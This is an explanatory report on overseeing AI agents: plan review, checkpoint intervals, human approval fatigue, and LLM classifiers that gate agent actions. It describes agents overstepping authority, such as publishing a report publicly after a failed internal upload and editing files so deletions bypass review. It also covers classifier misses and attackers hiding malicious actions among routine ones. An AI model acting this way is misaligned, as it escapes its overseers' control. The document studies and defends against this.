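Even so, the two rates aren't directly comparable. A plan contains many decisions, and one objection is enough to reject it. If users objected to each decision 3% of the time, independently, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they read each part of a plan no more carefully than a permission request. In addition, most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval.

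Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty. A user might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. If f is the share of plans that are faulty, C the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, the rejection rate is

R = fC + (1 − f)F

A rejection rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer can tell faulty plans from sound ones. Suppose one plan in five is faulty. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the faulty plans and 26% of the sound ones rejects 39% of plans overall, the same as a reviewer who can't tell them apart and rejects 39% of each. Measuring detection would require giving users plans with known faults, as He, Demartini and Gadiraju did.

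### Asking questions before committing

A plan can follow the request exactly and still be wrong because the request left something out. The agent can ask questions first, but each question uses up some of the person's patience, and the answers may change later.

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) present Drift-Bench++, a benchmark built around both problems. They represent what the user wants as a set of conditions, such as a product's features and maximum price, then write a request that conveys it badly. The request may omit a condition, state a wrong value, rest on a false belief or be vague. Two language models must agree on how the request differs from the real intent. A program then carries out both versions to confirm that the difference affects the outcome as expected.

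A simulated user answers the agent's questions but has limited patience:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − c(aₜ)

Here bₜ is the patience left at turn t, and c(aₜ) is the amount the agent's action uses up. A proposal that the user rejects uses more than a question does. If patience starts at 5, each question uses 1 and each rejected proposal uses 3 (invented figures), the agent could ask two questions and have one proposal rejected. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

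The user's intent can also change during the conversation, either because the user loses patience or because a question makes them reconsider. The user doesn't fully state the change, so the agent has to ask about it. In the invoice task, if the agent asks "How large a price difference should I report?", the manager might decide that every difference matters but say so only for stationery.

Better interaction consistently improved results, but agents still performed far worse than when they had the user's full and current intent. The users were simulated, though Zhang and colleagues found the same kinds of miscommunication in real sessions on a commercial agent platform.

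People seem willing to answer questions at this stage. Five of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to ask more when a task was underspecified, and two preferred several questions at once. Knowing what to ask is harder. For example, an agent that has seen only one price list has no reason to ask which one is current.

### Checking a plan against formal rules

A program can do part of the review if somebody has written the conditions as formal rules. Dantas and colleagues write a plan as π = (a₁, …, aₙ), where each a is an action. The program has to decide whether π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan satisfies the rule φ. Researchers most often write such rules in temporal logic, which can express what must hold at each moment or in what order things must happen. The manager's rule about payments could be

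G(pay → approved)

where G means "at every point in the plan" and the arrow means "only if". A plan that schedules the cleaning payment before approval breaks the rule, and the program can point to the exact step. A similar rule could require the current price list for every price comparison. The program could apply it only if the plan named the list.

This kind of checking works well when every possible route through a task is fixed in advance. A tool called AgentProof can check workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55% failed a rule about human approval.

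Plans that can branch in many ways are much harder to check. According to the survey, current methods can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more. The number of situations a program may have to consider grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If every step could turn out in two ways, a 20-step plan would have about a million possible histories and a 50-step plan about a quadrillion. The invoice task is short enough for formal checking, but a large software project isn't.

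The rules may also be wrong, because models often mistranslate plain requests into formal language. In one evaluation, asking the user about ambiguous wording raised the share of correct translations into temporal logic from 44.4% to 86.1%. A manager who can't read the formula would still have trouble spotting the remaining errors.

A second language model can also criticise the plan, which requires no formal rules. In one study of tasks for robots and similar agents, this caught up to 90% of errors, and up to 100% of the errors it reported were real. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high. They also warn that a model capable of writing an unsafe plan can justify that plan when asked to review it.

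### When the plan has to change

The main objection to plan review is that the accepted plan may have to change once work begins. A website is down, a file is missing, or an answer from the manager makes half the steps unnecessary. Magentic-UI had to replan in 52.9% of tasks on one web benchmark. Most agents in use choose their steps as they go, and Dantas and colleagues found no method that could guarantee in advance that a plan built this way is safe. When a step breaks a rule, most of the systems they reviewed block it or stop. One system can substitute a permitted action, but none can produce a new sequence of steps that provably follows the rules.

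Magentic-UI asks the user to approve every new plan. This is safe, but three of the 12 participants found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change. If people must approve every small revision, they may stop reading the important ones.

A more practical rule is to review the plan again only when a change affects the goal, the agent's authority or a step that is hard to reverse. In the invoice task, this would give:

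| Change during the run | What it affects | Review again? |
|---|---|---|
| The mailbox search fails, so the agent looks through the messages by date | Only the method | No |
| The agent decides to leave out invoices that have no order number | The goal | Yes |
| It wants to correct a supplier's address in the company directory | Its authority | Yes |
| It wants to schedule the cleaning payment to avoid a late fee | Its authority and an irreversible step | Yes |
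| A supplier's email gives new bank details for a payment | An irreversible step | Yes |

An irreversible step has to be reviewed before the agent takes it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent must resolve any consequential choice in the plan before starting work that depends on it. If the agent later makes a material change, it reviews that change at the end of its response, before reporting to the user. This is soon enough to correct a report or a worksheet, but a payment order may already have reached the bank.

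Someone also has to decide which changes are important enough to review. An agent that believes it is allowed to pay urgent bills will not treat scheduling a payment for one as a change to its authority. A program that compares each action with the accepted plan doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, but the plan must be detailed enough to check actions against.

The rule would still miss the fault at step 6. Opening last year's price list changes neither the goal nor the agent's authority, and the agent can undo it by closing the file, but a later payment depends on which list it uses. The manager could therefore add a fourth trigger for any change or uncertainty in the information behind an irreversible step. An agent that found two price lists would then have to ask which to use before comparing prices, but an agent that noticed only the old one would carry on.

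## Checkpoints and human approval during the run

An accepted plan leaves the agent many choices to make during the run, such as which price list to open. A checkpoint pauses the run until a person or program has reviewed it. Whoever sets one up has to decide when the run should pause, what the reviewer will see and how far to rely on the review. The last decision is the hardest, because reviewers miss a lot. In one experiment, 1,053 testers stopped fewer than one in seven plainly dangerous commands.

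### What can trigger a checkpoint

| Trigger | In the invoice run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval | The agent pauses after every five steps | A payment that goes out between two pauses |
| An irreversible action | It pauses before scheduling a payment or emailing suppliers | The wrong price list, since opening a file is easy to undo |
| A change of task | It pauses when it moves from preparing payments to making them | Faults within the original task |
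| The agent's own doubt | It finds two price lists and asks which is current | Any error the agent is unaware of |
| A monitor's alarm | A program notices a payment with no approval on record | Anything the program can't recognise |

Pausing before irreversible actions adds few interruptions, because agents rarely take them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the company's own model, to classify nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and Claude rated 0.8% of them irreversible. Almost half the calls were software work, so an agent that pays bills would need to pause more often. The invoice run needs two pauses, one before the payments at step 17 and one before the supplier emails at step 19.

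A change of task is harder to spot, because the goal may stay the same. Anthropic describes a case in which its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The agent was still trying to deliver the report, but permission to save a file internally doesn't cover publishing it. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that an agent should need fresh authorisation whenever the task changes in this way, and that the surrounding system should decide whether the new action is allowed. An agent looking for a way to finish is a poor judge of its own workaround. The proposal still requires someone to define where one task ends and another begins.

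### How often to check

Fault-tolerant computing has a formula for setting a fixed interval between checkpoints. A long computation periodically saves a copy of its work so that a crash doesn't destroy everything, and John Young (1974) and John Daly (2006) worked out how often it should do so. For an agent, let k be the number of steps between checks, c the time a check takes, measured in steps of work, and M the average number of steps between errors.

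Spread over the interval, the check costs c/k per step. An error occurs at any given step with probability 1/M. On average it falls halfway through the interval, so the agent has to redo k/2 steps. The extra work per step is therefore

W(k) = c/k + k/(2M)

Frequent checks make the first term large, and infrequent checks make the second term large. The total is smallest where the derivative, −c/k² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

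k* = √(2cM)

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, software agents made a new mistake in about 3% of steps, or one step in 33. If a check takes as much work as one step, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 1 × 33), or about eight steps.

This version assumes that an error reveals itself at once, as a crash does. Most agent errors stay hidden until somebody looks, so the agent carries on to the end of the interval and has to redo all of it. The second term becomes k/M and the best interval falls to √(cM), or about six steps. An exact calculation also allows for new mistakes during the repeated work. If every step must be right, a stretch of k steps succeeds with probability (1 − 1/M)ᵏ, and the total work per useful step is

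(k + c) / (k(1 − 1/M)ᵏ)

| Steps between checks | Extra work for checking and redoing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 106% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 94% |

Checking every five steps is the least wasteful, but any interval from four to eight steps is nearly as good. Checking every step is about as wasteful as checking only at the end.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a rule of this kind for agents that return to the last approved state after a failed check. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts identified the cheapest interval between checks at every price of checking they tried. This supports the rule's arithmetic, but a person judging whether work matches someone's intent is much less reliable than the rule assumes.

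A check can also cost far more than a step. *Sherlock* (2025) measured programs that verify a language model's output and found that a single verification could raise the cost by up to 53.2 times and the time taken by up to 28.9 times. If a check costs as much as 53 steps, the Young-Daly formula gives an interval of 59 steps, nearly three invoice runs. Human review is expensive too. If the manager needs ten minutes for a review and the agent takes 30 seconds per step, c is 20 and the interval is 36 steps, even if the manager's time is worth no more than the agent's.

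Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) based the intervals between checks in *When Should Users Check?* on how people deal with errors. They watched eight people supervise agents on tasks that included copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result was wrong, people typically reviewed the steps from the beginning, corrected the error and had the agent redo the later steps. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

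The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In a trial with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The trial measured time, so it doesn't cover losses that redoing the work can't repair.

### Where the formula fails

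The Young-Daly rule assumes that a check catches every error and that redoing the work gives another chance to get it right, but the invoice agent may open the same wrong price list again. The rule also assumes that every check takes the same time, though a reviewer has more to read after eight steps than after two. Finally, it assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate, whereas mistakes cluster in difficult runs.

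An irreversible step needs a check before it, however recently the last one took place. With a check every five steps, the invoice run pauses after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. The agent schedules the cleaning company's payment at step 17 and emails the suppliers at step 19, so the manager would first see both at the final check, too late to recall the emails. Repeating a few steps can't undo such an error, so shortening the interval doesn't solve the problem.

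### When asking is worth the interruption

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, C the reviewer's catch rate and K the cost of interrupting the reviewer. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected loss is K + p(1 − C)L, because the reviewer misses a share 1 − C of wrong actions. Asking is worthwhile when

pCL > K

The figures below are invented, with an interruption costing $2.

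| Proposed action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Saved by asking at a 90% catch rate | Saved at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule the cleaning payment | 10% | $500 | $45.00 | $6.80 |
| Draft the payment for paper | 3% | $200 | $5.40 | $0.82 |
| Reformat the worksheet | 3% | $5 | $0.14 | $0.02 |

The agent should ask a careful manager to approve the paper payment, but asking a careless one costs more than it saves. Even then, the payment shouldn't go through unchecked. If the likely loss is serious and the reviewer is careless, the office needs a better check or an agent login that can't make payments.

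The formula helps a designer decide where to put checkpoints, but the agent may not use it to justify skipping one. The manager has reserved every payment for approval, so the agent exceeds its authority if it pays without asking because it calculated that the late fee outweighs the interruption.

The same trade-off appears in the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published in 2017. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows how good the action is, but the robot doesn't. In a simple version, the action is worth B if it is right and costs L if it is wrong. If F is the human's false alarm rate, the value of deferring compared with acting at once is

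pCL − (1 − p)FB

A human who never errs has C = 1 and F = 0, so deferring to them is worth pL and can't do harm. The value of deferring falls as the human makes more mistakes. If the human rejects actions at random, C and F are equal and the value becomes C(pL − (1 − p)B), which is negative for any action the robot has good reason to take. Subtracting K from the formula gives the asking rule with false alarms included.

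An agent that decided for itself when a person was worth asking would have less and less reason to consult someone whose judgment it considered poor. A designer who wants the agent to keep asking therefore can't leave that decision to the agent.

### What people catch

Anthropic published the largest of these measurements in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a specially built environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests to run commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

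Testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, a model that reviews each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If people's catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

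Anthropic released these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing poorly. The testers weren't protecting their own code and had nothing to lose. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a reviewer who rejected every request would have caught 100%. Tiredness may not fully explain the decline over a session, because the people who get through 50 requests may be those who click fastest.

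A catch rate of 13.6% is too low to fix by adding reviewers. Five independent checks would still miss 48% of dangerous actions (0.864⁵), and matching the classifier would take about 15. Real checks are less independent. If five people compare the paper payment with the supplier's invoice, all five will see $1,200 on both.

Behaviour outside the experiment also suggests that people pay little attention to approval requests. Claude Code users rarely reject one, and 62% have at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

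Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

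### Asking too often

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. If each request makes the reviewer a little less attentive, sending more actions for review can let more dangerous ones through.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's catch rate was

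r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − A))

where A is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. The reviewer catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each further review until the rate reaches 20%.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
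|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy left at least a quarter of the actions unreviewed. An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions tired the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

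Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which isn't based on observations of people. Anthropic's testers had an early catch rate of about 17%, below the 20% that the simulation assigns to an exhausted reviewer. Fatigue was therefore only part of their problem, and fewer requests alone might not have made them good at spotting dangerous commands.

Choosing which actions to send to a human is also difficult because reviewers may disagree about which are safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

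### Rules written in advance

Standing rules might reduce the number of approval requests, since a person could decide once that the agent may never delete anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

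Participants in one group approved or rejected every action. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in the last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent, including writing rules |
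|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model filters the requests | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Yan added participants to the rule-writing group late in the study, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the original participants. The difference in time could be due to chance.

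Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, they still had to approve or reject 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Heavy use of "ask" explains why the rules didn't help, but not why participants with rules blocked less overreach than those without. If participants with rules had approved requests at the same rate as people who saw every action (40.3%), about 80 overreach requests would have gone through, plus the 15 automatic ones. The group would then have blocked 61%, about the same as the group without rules. Instead, it approved 66.8% of the requests it saw. For example, people who chose "ask" for reading private messages then approved 74% of those requests, compared with 35% among people who saw every action.

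Yan can't say why more overreach went through overall. People who wrote "never" didn't see those requests, so the remaining approvals came from a more permissive group, but this can't explain the overall increase. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that an action reaching them had already passed some test.

For actions involving private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although every such action was overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Participants didn't know in advance what the assistant would try, and a category such as "spend money" covered both the airport ride they had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't. Yan suggests narrower rules, for instance by recipient or amount. A narrow rule would suit the invoice office, where "never schedule a payment" wouldn't block anything the manager wants the agent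 to do.

People who had to approve each action in this study caught about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, and rejected about 6% of the necessary actions. But the tasks were very different. In this study, seven of the 18 actions were overreach and the requests described them in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command in a long series of routine ones. A manager who sees one faulty payment a year is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

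### Agents that don't ask

An agent that pauses only when it is in doubt would spare the reviewer most requests. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well models judge when to pause. Each of its 156 scenarios has an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. For example, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder, and the agent proposes to move a file to the Trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

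The ten models tested were sensitive to some of these features. They acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action was irreversible, depending on the model, and at least 78 points less often when the user hadn't asked for it. But they still acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where at least two of the three human annotators would have held back. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

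Another test had models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. Every model asked for permission less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments, but asked the user in only 4.2% of runs in which it had to act. The cause is unclear because the tests differ in several ways. For example, models in the second test did not see the proposed action, and sometimes chose a different one that may not have needed permission. Even so, a developer who relied on the judging test would expect far more questions than users would get.

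The three models tested did much better when a written policy determined whether to ask, choosing correctly 97% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. "Ask me before any payment" is therefore a more dependable trigger than "ask me if you're unsure", provided the rule is still in the agent's record when the agent reaches the payment. AuthorizationBench found less overreach among agents that consulted the user, but most of those that consulted and still overreached had asked too late.

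The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts after a person approves. When a model asked for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led it to act in 117 of 120 cases, but the same reply did so only a third of the time when the model asked about timing. If an agent asks "Shall I pay the cleaning bill now, or wait until Friday?", a manager who replies "yes" hasn't told it when to pay.

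### What experienced users do

In everyday use, people move away from approving each action. According to Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, so it can contain many steps.

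Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, from approving actions beforehand to letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The company argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. In its view, people need to be able to monitor the agent and intervene.

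The interruptions could have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). The figures also don't show how many faults people missed. Stepping in afterwards suits software, where people can test the result and undo a change, but in the invoice office, a manager who notices the supplier emails as they go out is too late to stop them.

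The agent provides some of the oversight itself by stopping to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

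### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, because of how current agents are designed, supervising them makes people worse at it. The user has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, reading long records that appear faster than anyone can follow. People tend to accept a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, and after repeated approvals, approving becomes a habit.

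In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term concern among the "ironies of automation": operators who hand over routine work lose the practice they need for the rare occasions when they have to take control. A manager who no longer matches invoices will gradually forget what paper should cost. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train new models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write reassuring summaries over agents that do sound work.

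The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. Anthropic's experiment and Yan's study both show people approving things they shouldn't, and the drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with attention fading within a session. Neither shows a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of language models, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. The training loop is a prediction. Anthropic's field data also don't fully fit the argument, because users interrupted more often, which they wouldn't do if they had simply stopped paying attention.

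Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and a convincing explanation can increase misplaced trust. Finally, they reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has shown that such models are coming and the ratings used to train them come from the same fallible people.

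Their remedies fall into six groups. The examples here apply each one to the invoice office.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The manager writes down the expected price of a large order before seeing the agent's figure |
| Better-designed decisions | The manager reviews all draft payments in one table that shows the invoice price, the list price and the date of the list |
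| Monitoring the reviewer | A bookkeeper plants a faulty draft and records whether the manager catches it |
| Training and practice | The manager matches one batch of invoices by hand each month |
| Limits on workload | Two managers take turns, with breaks during long reviews |
| Suitable roles | The person who approves payments knows the prices and gains nothing from approving quickly |

The table of drafts addresses the fault at step 6 most directly, because it would show last year's date beside the $1,200 price. Planting errors is the only remedy here that measures what share of errors a reviewer catches, and Anthropic's experiment used the same method. But it is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager might get better at finding planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. People may also resist the added friction, since early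 evidence suggests that they dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

Rotation, breaks and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer being alert at the moment of approval. But they improve reviewing over weeks, and can't stop a payment that a tired manager has just approved.

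## Automatic review of each action

A program can review every action before it executes, without tiring over a long session. Most of these programs use a language model, which has to judge from a partial record whether the user authorised the action. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

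### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes three routes that an action can take:

| Action | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files, or anything a narrow user rule allows | Goes ahead | Reading changes nothing, and the user has already decided on the rest |
| Editing files inside the project folder | Goes ahead | Version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, lets people inspect and reverse the edits |
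| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside services | Goes to a classifier | These actions can do real damage |

Auto mode suspends broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers in one word, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it gets the same input again and reasons about it before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a small share need the second, which is slower and more expensive.

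The prompt tells the classifier to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. It checks the action for violations of more than 20 rules against things like irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company and interfering with other people's work. Then it looks for listed exceptions and finally considers what the user authorised. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks.

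After an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. If the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions while running unattended, the program ends the run because there is nobody to ask.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the results that tools return, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

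In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overreach, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier can't check where the agent got the details of an action. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. In the invoice run, the classifier would receive the request to draft a $1,200 payment but not the invoice or the price list.

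### How it reads consent

The classifier's instructions treat a user's request as authorising only what it states. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a change.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of approval. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as approval for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. In another case, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as approval of the new one. The classifier didn't check whether the apparent consent covered the full effect of the new action.

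The same could happen in the invoice run. If the manager writes "the cleaning bill looks fine" at step 13, they have confirmed the bill but haven't authorised the agent to schedule the payment. A classifier could still treat the message as approval. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt and found no version that fixed the problem without making the classifier worse overall. People rarely spell out everything they approve, so a classifier that required exact wording would also block many actions they wanted.

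### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on real actions by its employees' agents, real cases of overreach, and artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

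The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate on similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew it from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The false alarm rate comes from a much larger sample, but that sample covers coding work at one company.

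In August 2026, Anthropic reported a further test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding runs. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This result doesn't replace the 17% miss rate on honest overreach, which looks different from an attack. The classifier's 89% catch rate in the comparison with human testers also came from an easier test, which used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

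### The AmPermBench test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a far higher miss rate, 81%. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or branches. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items they could cover and how risky the setting is. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while others refer loosely to stale jobs across a range of tickets. An answer key lists exactly which items the agent may change.

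Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in auto mode in April 2026 and took or proposed 253 actions that would change something. Another model compared each action with the answer key, and a human checker agreed with that model on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
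| File edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits skipped the classifier because auto mode treats edits inside the project folder as routine. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the file listing the items instead. It wasn't trying to avoid review. Anthropic's reason for exempting edits makes sense for source code, but a file in the project folder may also control a live system, so editing it can have immediate effects.

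The exemption explains only about 11 points of the 81%, since the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of those actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only slightly, from 29.7% to 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different actions. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which someone had noticed the overreach. AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side, and its requests leave the boundary between them vague.

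### When the limits are missing from the request

A retest in November 2026 suggests that the vague boundary is the main cause. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each has a checker, a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the tool calls, while the one in Codex also reads shortened tool results and can look up further facts.

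In the original runs, the checkers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. For instance, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files even though the request hadn't mentioned ownership.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

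| Program | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's rate on the original requests differs from the 54% above because the checker doesn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 unauthorised actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three rounds. The table also isn't a fair ranking of the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

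Checking actions with a stronger model from the same developer didn't solve the problem. Misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from ten to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which the program treats as a block. The number of authorised actions blocked in other tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Extra information helped only when the limits were stated. When nine models took the same test, adding tool results to the original requests left the miss rate at about 60%. With the limits stated, the miss rate was 9% without tool results and 2% with them. Knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker unless it also knows that colleagues' jobs are off limits.

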